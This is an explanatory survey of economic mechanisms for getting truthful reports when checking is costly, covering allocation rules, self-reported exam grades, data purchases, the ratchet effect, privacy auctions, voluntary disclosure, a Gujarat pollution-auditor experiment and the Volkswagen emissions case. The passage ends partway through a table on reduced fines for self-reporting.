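The cut-off of 0.4 is the point at which a study is just worth its cost. If town B reports 0.4, giving the hospital to town A unseen is worth 0.5 on average. Studying the higher report is worth 0.58 on average, minus the cost of 0.08, which is also 0.5. For a general distribution of values, the cut-off t* solves

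E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c,

where t is the favoured town's value and c is the cost of studying it. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives t* = √(2c). If the towns' studies differ in cost, the government compares values after subtracting the cost of each study.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is essentially of this form, or a random choice among equally good rules of this form. The government should favour the town with the highest t* − c. Other things being equal, this is the town that is more expensive to study, has better prospects, or has a less uncertain value. The favoured town may still rarely win. In one of their examples, the favoured party wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because it is very expensive to check, while its rival costs almost nothing to check and is nearly always worth more than the favoured party's average value.

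Favouring parties that are hard to check could encourage them to make themselves harder to check, if they can. In the example, town B gets the hospital 42% of the time. If it kept its records so disordered that a study cost more than 0.5, the government would do best to favour town B, whose chance would rise to 58%. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat the cost of checking as fixed, so their rule does not guard against this.

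The same reasoning applies when a group decides whether to adopt a policy. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) finds that each member should choose between casting a simple vote, which counts for a standard amount, and making a specific claim that counts for more. The person in charge discounts each claim by the cost of checking it, and checks only the claims that would change the decision. Erlanson and Kleiner suggest that the European Commission could review mergers similarly, crediting every merger with a standard efficiency gain without proof and investigating a larger claim only if it would decide the case.

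Their explanation for the standard amount also fits the indebted borrower. The members most tempted to exaggerate are those least likely to get their way by being honest. If only a few members are in that position, treating them slightly better changes few decisions but makes lying less attractive to them, so the person in charge can check everyone else's claims less often.

### When a liar keeps part of the prize

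A government that checks claims before deciding can deny a liar the hospital altogether, but often the truth comes out only after the decision. For example, a college learns how able a scholarship student is during the course, when it has already paid out part of the money. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that the truth always emerges at no cost, and that the college can then take back at most a fraction c of what the prize is worth to the winner.

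If the college gives the scholarship to the applicant who reports the highest ability, every applicant reports the maximum. A weak applicant has almost no chance of winning honestly, so even a small part of a scholarship is worth lying for. Stronger applicants then have to exaggerate too, and the college ends up choosing at random.

If the college can take back a share c of the scholarship from an applicant who lied, honesty requires that every applicant's chance of winning be at least 1 − c times the best applicant's chance. When c is three quarters, the weakest applicant must have at least a quarter of the strongest applicant's chance. Suppose there are ten applicants, whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The college does best to set a cutoff at two thirds and give applicants an average chance of 20% above it and 5% below it. A weak applicant who claims to be above the cutoff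 wins 20% of the time but keeps only a quarter of the scholarship, so lying is worth no more than the 5% chance they get by being honest. The college can do this by shortlisting everyone above the cutoff and a few of the others, chosen by lottery, and then drawing the winner at random from the shortlist.

The winner's average ability is then two thirds. A college that could see everyone's ability would pick the best of the ten, whose ability averages 0.91. The average already reaches two thirds with three applicants, and more applicants don't raise it, because the college must still give each weak applicant a quarter of a strong applicant's chance. To reach 0.91, the college would have to be able to take back 99% of the scholarship's value. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's rule is slightly different with only two applicants. The college accepts reports only within a limited range and chooses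 the higher one.

### Grading people on their own word

When the decision is a grade or a payment for each person, one person can gain without another losing. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes an examiner who sets a home exam and asks students to report their own scores, from 0 to 1. The examiner can call some students in to retake the exam under supervision, which reveals their true scores. Every student wants the highest possible grade. The examiner wants honesty to be a dominant strategy, must never give honest students less than their true score, and cannot give anyone a grade below −ξ. If ξ is 0, the worst punishment is a grade of zero.

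The examiner chooses a cut-off γ. Students who report γ or less receive γ and never have to retake the exam. A student who reports a higher score t has to retake it with probability

q = (t − γ)/(t + ξ).

The student receives t if there is no retake or the retake confirms the report, and −ξ if the retake shows it was false. With γ = 0.2, a student who reports 0.6 must retake the exam with probability 2/3 if ξ = 0 and 1/4 if ξ = 1.

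To see why honesty is best, consider a student who falsely reports a score t above γ. The expected grade is

(1 − q)t − qξ = t − q(t + ξ) = t − (t − γ) = γ.

A student who falsely reports γ or less also receives γ. Every lie is therefore worth exactly γ, regardless of the student's true score or what the others do. An honest student receives the higher of their true score and γ, and so never does worse than a liar.

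The drawback of this rule is that students whose true score is below γ get a better grade than they deserve. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average excess is γ²/2.

| Cut-off γ | Average overgrading | Share of students who retake the exam, ξ = 0 | Share of students who retake the exam, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 67% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% |
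| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |

Raising γ from 0 to 0.2 costs very little accuracy and removes about half the retakes when the examiner cannot give negative grades.

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule meeting the three requirements can use fewer retakes for the same overgrading. Take any such rule, and let g be the most that a liar can expect under it. Every honest student must expect at least g, so students with scores below g are overgraded by at least as much as under a cut-off of g. A student who reports t and does not have to retake the exam must receive at least t, since the report might be honest. A liar who reports t therefore expects at least (1 − q)t − qξ. Since a liar can expect at most g, q must be at least (t − g)/(t + ξ), which is the probability that Meir and colleagues use.

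The proof that students do best by reporting honestly does not depend on how scores are distributed. The examiner needs the distribution only to choose γ, and can estimate it from the reports. To preserve the incentive to be honest, the examiner sets each student's cut-off using only the other students' reports, which adds at most 1/n to the average overgrading among n students. Using scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that having 20% of students retake the test would keep average overgrading below 5% of the maximum grade. They also apply the rule to American incomes in 2013. If nobody owes more than 40% of their income and the penalty for cheating is to lose all of it, a tax office can tax everyone correctly by auditing 30% of taxpayers. If it capped everyone's rate at 25%, it would have to audit only 14.6%, but would lose tax worth an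 average of 0.3% of income.

### Noisy checks

The rule fails if a retake is only a rough measure of ability. An honest student with a true score of 0.7 may get 0.6 on the retake, and the examiner would treat this as proof of a lie. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest students receive at least their true score on average.

Their simplest solution makes a student who reports r retake the exam with probability r. Students who avoid the retake receive r + 1/4. Those who retake the exam and score s receive 2s − 3/4, whatever they reported. If a student's true average is t, the expected grade is

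(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2rt − r²,

which is highest when r = t. A high report brings a better grade if there is no retake, but makes a retake more likely, and the retake is worth less to a weaker student.

This solution needs many more retakes. With evenly spread scores, half the students retake the exam, average overgrading is 0.083, and the lowest possible grade is −0.75. If retakes were perfect, the earlier rule would achieve the same overgrading and lowest grade with only 11% of students retaking the exam. Better accuracy requires harsher penalties. If the examiner cannot give negative grades, Meir and colleagues conjecture that no rule is better than choosing at random between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks.

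A student could also do badly in a retake on purpose, but nobody gains by it under these rules because a higher retake score never lowers the grade. This depends on students wanting to look able. If they wanted to look less able than they are, a poor retake score would not prove that an earlier report of low ability was honest.

### Lies that only some parties can tell

Students in a supervised exam can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont analysed such limits in 1986. In their model, the reports a party can make depend on its true type, and the regulator knows which types can pass for which others. They found that the revelation principle, which lets a theorist consider only mechanisms with honest reports, can then fail.

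Suppose water treatment plants have a capacity of 10, 20 or 30 units, and an inspector can detect an exaggeration only if it is larger than 10 units. So a plant with 10 can pass for one with 20 but not 30, and a plant with 20 can pass for one with 30. The regulator wants to license only plants with a capacity of at least 20. If it licenses every plant that reports 20 or more, those with a capacity of 10 will report 20 and get a licence.

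The regulator can get licences to the right plants by approving only those that report 30. Plants with a capacity of 20 then get a licence by falsely reporting 30, which plants with a capacity of 10 cannot do. No rule can achieve the same result with honest reports, because it would have to license plants that report 20, and plants with a capacity of 10 can report 20 too.

Under the usual proof of the revelation principle, a plant with a capacity of 20 that reports "30" would instead report "20" and get the same result. Here that change lets a plant with a capacity of 10 claim the result too, because it can report "20" but not "30". Green and Laffont showed that the principle still holds if, whenever one type can pass for a second and the second for a third, the first can also pass for the third. This condition is met when plants can hide any part of their capacity but cannot exaggerate it,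 but not when an inspector overlooks small exaggerations. Costly inspections raise a similar difficulty, and Ben-Porath and colleagues had to prove their own version of the principle before they could consider only honest mechanisms.

When parties cannot make certain false reports, a regulator may be able to get honest reports without payments. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, describe an earlier result by Dimitris Fotakis, Piotr Krysta and Carmine Ventre about a government that allocates licences to sell goods in various cities. Because the government can inspect a company's stock, the company can understate what a licence is worth to it but cannot overstate it. If each company wants one particular set of cities, then any allocation rule that payments could make truthful is truthful without them. The result fails if a company would be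 content with either of two different sets.

Ceppi and colleagues ask which lies a regulator can safely leave unchecked. They call a false report harmless if it never gets the party an outcome it prefers to the one it would get by being honest. The regulator then needs to be able to detect only the other lies. Many lies are harmless if the rule that turns reports into outcomes involves no chance, or if it picks at random among rules that each make honesty the best choice. Far fewer are harmless if honesty is best only on average over the rule's random choices.

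### Buying data of unknown quality

A buyer often knows neither the seller's cost nor the quality of the goods. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) combines an auction to deal with unknown cost and a test to deal with unknown quality. The buyer wants data to estimate some quantity, such as how often a computer program labels images as people would. Each seller knows what a sample costs it to produce and how noisy its samples are. Noisier data are worth less because the buyer needs more samples to reach the same accuracy.

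Each seller bids a price per sample and states how noisy its data is, measured by variance. The buyer multiplies price by variance to get a score, the price per unit of information, and chooses the seller with the lowest score. As in Vickrey's auction, the runner-up's score determines the winner's payment.

Suppose seller A has a cost of $1 per sample and a variance of 4, for a score (cost times variance) of 4, and seller B has a cost of $3 and a variance of 3, for a score of 9. If the buyer values accuracy enough to buy 400 samples from A, it pays $2.25 for each, which matches B's price per unit of information. The total is $900, and A makes a profit of $500. If A falsely reports a variance of 2, the buyer thinks 200 samples are enough and pays $4.50 for each. A still receives $900 but makes a profit of $700, and the buyer's estimate has twice the variance the buyer expected.

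To prevent this, the buyer measures the variance of the delivered data and pays nothing if it is higher than the seller stated. If the measurement is exact, reporting both the true cost and the true variance is a dominant strategy for the seller. With a finite number of samples, however, the measurement is noisy. If the buyer simply compares the measured variance with the stated one, an honest seller fails about half the time and goes unpaid for data already delivered.

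Honest firms may again leave, because having to deliver without pay acts as a fine. An honest winner profits on average only if its chance of passing is greater than its own score divided by the runner-up's. For A this ratio is 4/9, so a test that A passes half the time leaves it an average profit of only $50. If B's score were 6, the ratio would be 2/3, and A would do better to stay out.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend a lenient test, which rejects a claim only if the data give strong evidence against it. A seller's best reports are then close to the truth. The seller slightly overstates the variance to make failing the test less likely, and asks a slightly higher price to cover the remaining risk. Both distortions shrink as the buyer purchases more data. If measurement errors roughly follow a bell curve, the distortions are at most proportional to √(log N/N) for N samples, a bound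 that is about seven times smaller at 10,000 samples than at 100.

They also simulated sellers of human labels for a public set of images. Each seller stated how many independent people had labelled each image. A buyer cannot check this by counting labels, because a seller may reuse labels or hire people who copy one another. Without a test, sellers did best to exaggerate as much as possible. With a strict test, they did best to understate their quality considerably. With a lenient test, they did best to understate it only slightly, and their best report moved towards the truth faster as the buyer put more weight on accuracy.

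Hu and colleagues assume that sellers know the quality of their data and cannot change it. The test also works only if the buyer can measure that quality from the delivered data alone.

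## What if the answer, or the refusal to answer, gives the secret away?

So far, a party has had to consider only how its report affects the current decision. But the regulator may also use the report when it next sets the rules, and outsiders may learn something from the price the party asks or from its refusal to answer.

### Honest this year, squeezed next year

Planners usually base a factory's targets at least partly on its previous output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, points out that its managers must then weigh a larger reward now against a more demanding target later. Economists use the term *ratchet effect* for managers holding back production to keep future targets low.

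The water firm from the earlier example faces the same choice. Its unit cost is either $2 million or $4 million, with equal probability. For a single year, the regulator's best menu pays $24 million for 8 units or $16 million for 4, and a low-cost firm earns a profit of $8 million from either contract. Suppose the regulator will buy water again next year and cannot commit to ignoring what it learns this year.

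If the firm chooses 8 units, the regulator concludes that its cost is 2 and next year offers only 16 for 8 units, which leaves no profit. If the firm chooses 4 units and the regulator concludes that its cost is 4, the regulator next year offers 24 for 6 units, which would earn a low-cost firm 12. Over the two years, a low-cost firm earns 8 by being honest and 20 by lying.

The regulator could raise this year's payment for 8 units by 12, to 36. But then a high-cost firm would also take the large contract, make a profit of 4, and refuse next year's offer. To stop each type of firm from posing as the other, the large contract must earn a low-cost firm at least 12 more than the small one, and a high-cost firm no more. Each extra unit costs a high-cost firm 2 more than it costs a low-cost firm, so the large contract must be for at least 6 more units than the small one. The best such pair pays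 36 for 9 units and 12 for 3.

Alternatively, the regulator can offer every firm 24 for 6 units this year, learn nothing, and use the single-year menu next year. Economists call this *pooling*, because both types of firm give the same answer. The table shows the regulator's average net gain over the whole period.

| Regulator's approach | Next contract lasts one year | Next contract lasts two years |
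|---|---|---|
| Get the types to reveal themselves in the first year | 38.5 | 50 |
| Offer everyone the same contract in the first year | 38 | 58 |
| Commit to the single-year menu throughout | 40 | 60 |

When the next contract lasts two years, a low-cost firm gains 24 from the regulator's mistake, so the quantities in the first-year contracts must differ by 12 units. With that gap, the regulator does best by buying 12 units from a low-cost firm for 48, exactly what the water is worth, and nothing from a high-cost firm. The regulator does much better by pooling.

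The regulator does better still if it can commit to ignoring the firm's first answer. Laffont and Tirole show that it should then offer the same contracts in both periods. A plan with different contracts in each period gives the firm the same incentives as a one-period lottery between them, and replacing the lottery with its average does at least as well.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; published as an article in 1985) studies a planner that pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit. A productive firm can hide by producing as little as a weaker firm would. It then loses some of this year's payoff but gains next year if the planner mistakes it for a weaker firm. The firm hides if the loss is small and reveals itself if the loss is large enough. In between, it hides with some probability, so the planner learns only partly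 how productive the firm is.

In one example, doubling the bonus quadruples the loss from hiding, so a planner may want to pay a higher bonus in the first year than it would if there were only one year. The planner may also set terms so tough that a weak firm produces nothing at first, because a strong firm then gives up more by imitating the weak one. This can be the best policy even if the planner would want both firms to produce when there is only one year.

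The problem gets worse with many possible types. In the earlier treatment plant example, a firm would spend between $100 million and $110 million without any effort to save money, and saving $e million took effort worth $e²/40 million. Suppose the contract shares costs, and the firm slacks off just enough to look $100,000 less efficient than it is. Because its effort was at the most profitable level, this small departure costs it only $250. The next year, the regulator sets a target that is $100,000 too easy, which is worth almost $100,000 to the firm.

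A bonus large enough to stop this would attract slightly less efficient firms, which could take it and leave. Laffont and Tirole prove that when efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period contract gets every firm to reveal its efficiency. At best, firms sort themselves into groups that each share one recorded cost. With this effort cost, and next year counting as much as this one, the groups' recorded costs must be more than $20 million apart, although the firms' underlying costs differ by at most $10 million. If the range of possible efficiencies is narrow, a regulator that wants a simple arrangement does best to set a single cost target for every firm.

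Regulators could avoid this by committing themselves in advance, but Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners generally do not. A new official may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise, long-term plans are expensive to write, and a planner may later get new information it wants to use. Freixas and colleagues also mention a typist who is given more work for working quickly. The companies that Ofgem regulates have a similar reason to hide how cheaply they can operate, since revealing it may lead to a smaller budget next time.

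### Putting a price on privacy

A price can also reveal something about the person who asks for it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a hospital's 1,000 patients have an embarrassing disease, and must compensate patients for using their records. The hospital has the records, so patients cannot lie about their health, but they can exaggerate how much a loss of privacy would harm them. Ghosh and Roth (2010) design auctions for this situation in *Selling Privacy at Auction*.

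*Differential privacy*, a standard from computer science, measures the loss of privacy. A calculation is ε-differentially private for a patient if changing that patient's record cannot multiply the probability of any result by more than e^ε. The same limit applies to anything that happens because of the result. If a patient had a 5% chance of being refused insurance, a calculation with ε = 0.01 could raise it to at most 5.05%. The hospital adds random error to the published number to achieve this, and a smaller ε requires a larger error.

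In the simplest version, a patient with sensitivity v loses v × ε dollars. The auction asks all 1,000 patients for their v and buys ε = 0.01 from the 900 with the lowest bids. The hospital counts how many of those 900 have the disease, adds 50 to allow for the other 100, and adds a random error that averages 100 in size. Between 0 and 100 of the excluded patients have the disease, so adding 50 is wrong by at most 50, even if the most secretive patients are the sick ones. The published number is within 160 of the truth at least two times in three.

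Each of the 900 receives what the patient with the lowest bid outside the group would have lost. If that patient's v is $2,000, each payment is $20 and the total is $18,000. As in Vickrey's auction, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy. Ghosh and Roth also prove that any method of similar accuracy must buy roughly this much privacy from roughly this many people. For a researcher with a fixed budget, they propose a second auction, which adds patients from the lowest bid up until an equal share of the budget would no longer cover the next patient's loss.

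Both auctions pay patients for the use of their records, but not for what their bids reveal. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits a cancer specialist and then asks much more for her privacy. Anyone who can infer her bid learns something about her health.

Ghosh and Roth therefore ask whether an auction can protect both bids and records, and also compensate patients for any loss of privacy. They prove that if v has no upper limit, no auction that asks for v directly can do all this and still guarantee a better estimate than always answering 500.

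The proof relies on the researcher seeing the total payment. Any better estimate requires the patients' values of ε to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If every patient's v were $1 billion, the researcher would have to pay at least $288 million, so a total of $18,000 would be impossible. But if the bids are private too, changing them can multiply the probability of each total only by a limited factor, so a total that is impossible under one set of bids is impossible under all of them. Because v can be arbitrarily large, the same argument rules out every finite total.

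The proof would not apply if v had an upper limit, but patients with a v above that limit would refuse to take part. If those patients are more likely to be ill, the estimate will be too low by an amount the researcher cannot measure, which is the bias the auction was supposed to remove.

*Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) avoids the problem by not asking for v. Its example is a database of damaged cars, whose owners have more to lose from disclosure because their cars would sell for less. The buyer publishes a contract with one payment for damaged cars and another for undamaged ones. Owners only accept or refuse, and the buyer checks the cars of those who accept.

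A refusal reveals nothing only if both kinds of owner are equally likely to refuse. Suppose the loss is spread evenly between $0 and $100 for owners of undamaged cars, and between $0 and $500 for owners of damaged ones. Payments of $80 and $400 would then persuade 80% of each group to answer. The buyer has to know these distributions accurately before it has bought any data, which seems difficult in a new market.

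Ligett and Roth (2012), in *Take it or Leave it*, do without this knowledge. Their surveyor approaches people at random and offers each a fixed payment. They assume that people who refuse lose nothing when the surveyor later analyses the answers of those who accepted. If a person's loss instead depended only on the survey's overall ε, she would bear the same loss whether she joined or refused, so the model would implausibly have her accept any payment above zero.

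The right definition of privacy is also open to some doubt. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) considers people who choose how much protection they get when sharing their body weight. Someone who is unusually heavy or light may demand more protection. The usual definition for this setting compares results when a person's weight changes but their demand stays the same, so it does not protect what the demand reveals about their weight. Chaudhuri and Courtade argue that Ghosh and Roth's definition has this weakness, and propose comparing results with and without the person's entire entry instead. Their methods work without knowing how weight and demand are related, but they assume that people report both honestly, so the question of payment remains open.

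### What silence reveals

A party that refuses to answer may reveal just as much. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that voluntary disclosure can reveal almost all private information. Suppose used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, in equal numbers. Each seller has a certificate that proves the car's value, and can show or hide it but cannot forge one. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth.

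If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $3,000. Sellers of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars would do better by showing their certificates. The remaining cars would then be worth $2,000 on average, so the seller of a $3,000 car would also show the certificate. That would lower the average to $1,500, and the seller of a $2,000 car would follow. Only the $1,000 cars would remain, and buyers would know their value without seeing a certificate. Economists call this *unravelling*. It needs no law or payment, because each seller wants to avoid being mistaken for someone with a worse car.

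Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose showing a certificate costs $600. The seller of a $2,000 car would net $1,400 by showing the certificate and $1,500 by staying silent, so sellers of $1,000 and $2,000 cars both stay silent.

It can also stop early if some sellers have no certificate, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half the sellers have none, whatever their car is worth. Buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who are hiding bad news. If sellers with certificates for $1,000 and $2,000 stay silent, the average car offered without a certificate is worth about $2,570, so both gain by staying silent. If 90% of sellers have certificates, buyers pay only about $1,710 for a car offered without one, so the seller of a $2,000 car prefers to disclose. The seller of a $1,000 car still gains by staying silent.

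The argument also depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One participant, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, senders who see a 2 or higher will report it, so receivers should take silence to mean 1.

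Senders usually reported high numbers but often withheld low ones. Receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing, and senders who expected this were more likely to stay silent. If receivers guess 2.2 on average after silence, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by saying nothing, even though those numbers average only 1.5. Participants came closer to the theory when they learned the true number after each round. Consumers rarely get such quick and clear feedback on a product whose maker withheld information about it.

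Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. In 2000, Alan Mathios reported on salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the fattier ones did not. After the law changed, the fattiest dressings lost market share. That should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about a missing label.

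### A reason not to find out

A law that requires companies to disclose bad news can discourage them from looking for it, because companies choose how much to find out. Steven Shavell pointed this out in a 1994 article and in later work with Mitchell Polinsky.

Suppose a machine is worth $100 million to a buyer if it is safe and $40 million if it is hazardous, with equal probability. Its maker can find out which by spending $10 million on a test, and buyers cannot see whether it has done so. Even if buyers pay $70 million for a machine without a test result, a maker that is free to hide bad results gains by testing. Half the time it can prove the machine is safe and charge $30 million more, and otherwise it stays silent, so the test brings in $15 million on average, which is more than it costs. Buyers can work this out, so they take silence as a sign of a hazard and pay only $40 million.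 Through this unravelling, buyers learn the result whether or not the maker discloses it.

If the law requires makers to publish every test result, and penalties are high enough that they comply, a maker that tests receives $100 million or $40 million depending on the result. This averages $60 million after the cost of the test. A maker that does not test has nothing to publish, and buyers pay it $70 million. The duty to disclose therefore removes the reason to test, and nobody learns whether the machine is safe.

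This is not always a loss. If buyers could do nothing with the result, the test would only change the price, and the $10 million would be wasted. If a warning would help them avoid accidents, they would pay more for a machine with a known hazard, and the maker might test even with a duty to disclose. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger when the hazard threatens the neighbours instead of the buyer. Buyers then won't pay more for a tested machine, while a bad result could lead a regulator to ban it.

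A regulator can respond by making the test compulsory, as governments do for new medicines. It then has to specify the test in some detail, because a maker that fears the result would otherwise choose a test that is unlikely to find anything. Compulsory testing also removes the excuse in Dye's model. When buyers know that every maker has a result, a maker that withholds its result can't pass for one that never tested.

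## Will the people who do the checking tell the truth?

Regulators that make a test compulsory often leave it to private auditors, and let each company choose and pay its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. These auditors need companies to keep hiring them, and a company with something to hide will prefer a lenient auditor.

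Threatening to take away a dishonest auditor's licence may not help. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients and earns $1,000 a year in profit from each. All 15 pollute more than the law allows, and each would replace an auditor that reported it. An honest auditor would then lose every client, so its licence would be worth nothing to it. Lying is more profitable even if the regulator exposes nine dishonest auditors in ten.

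If the regulator assigned the clients instead, an honest auditor would keep all 15, and losing a licence worth $15,000 a year would be a real penalty. A client could still offer a bribe, but if a false report had a one in five chance of being discovered, the bribe would have to be at least $3,000 to cover the expected loss of even one year's profit.

Credit ratings show some signs of the same problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

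### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

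The regulator considered the audit reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them, although the rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for not submitting an audit. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

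Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a new scheme and left the other 240 under the usual system.

| | Usual system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
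| Who checked the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus, in the second year only |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. They held certificates for a different class of plant, so they would never audit these plants themselves. In the second year, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the colleges'. They paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

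Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the usual system, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney gases, auditors at these plants had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing safe-looking numbers rather than just slightly lowering the high ones.

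Across all the pollutants measured, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports under the usual system than in the colleges' measurements. Under the new scheme, the gap was about 5 points. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the change, because nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new scheme.

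### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). For oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment. The legal limit was 30 and the average was 191. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

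The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from the regulator, even if auditors reported their pollution honestly. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

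The size of the average reduction is uncertain, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the usual system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants had poor records and their other samples were also very dirty.

Honest auditors also could not help with plants that did not submit an audit. About three in ten plants in each group failed to submit one each year, and the researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the usual system.

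### Which change made the difference

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that could afford only random assignment would not know whether to expect most of the improvement or almost none. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with occasional checks. If nobody checked, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If the fee were too low, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant might skip the measurements. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky's 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires supports part of this argument, since higher wages reduced corruption there only when the chance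 of an audit was reasonably high.

The bonuses probably had some effect of their own. The pollution that auditors reported under the new scheme fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because something else could have changed at the same time. The bonuses cannot explain the scheme's whole effect, since its auditors were already reporting more pollution in the first year.

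Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors. Nobody checked the colleges, and adding inspectors to check them would raise the question of whether those inspectors were truthful.

Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance. A plant could therefore run its pollution controls properly on the day of the visit and turn them down afterwards, in which case even an honest auditor's accurate measurement would understate the plant's usual pollution.

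### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the legal exhaust standard when the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested them in a laboratory. In normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. They worked under contract to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, and did not depend on Volkswagen or the EPA for the work. One car's emissions were 15 to 35 times the standard and another's were 5 to 20 times the standard, as WVU Today reported in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Neither the manufacturer's routine tests of cars already in use nor the EPA's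 spot checks had revealed a problem.

The EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, then investigated and demanded an explanation. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained "defeat devices", the legal term for anything that makes emission controls less effective in normal use.

Like the paper mill in Maine, Volkswagen had arranged for its equipment to behave differently during the measurement, so nobody had to bribe the laboratory or falsify its readings. More random inspections under the same laboratory conditions would not have helped.

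In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mainly on buying back or repairing cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. By 2020 the company put the total cost worldwide at more than €31 billion. The prospect of such losses had not deterred the company, presumably because the people responsible thought they were unlikely to be caught.

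### A smaller fine for confessing

Volkswagen admitted the violation only after regulators had found evidence of it. If firms confessed earlier, regulators could spend less looking for violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can encourage early confession with a reduced fine, without making violations more attractive.

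Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, inspects one in ten at random, and fines each violator it catches $1 million. An inspection costs $10,000 and always reveals any violation. A firm that breaks the rule pays $100,000 on average, so it breaks the rule only if that saves it more than $100,000. Suppose 300 firms would save that much. The regulator now offers a reduced fine of $100,000 to firms that confess, and inspects one in ten of the rest.

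| | No confession | Confession for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that break the rule | 300 | 300 |
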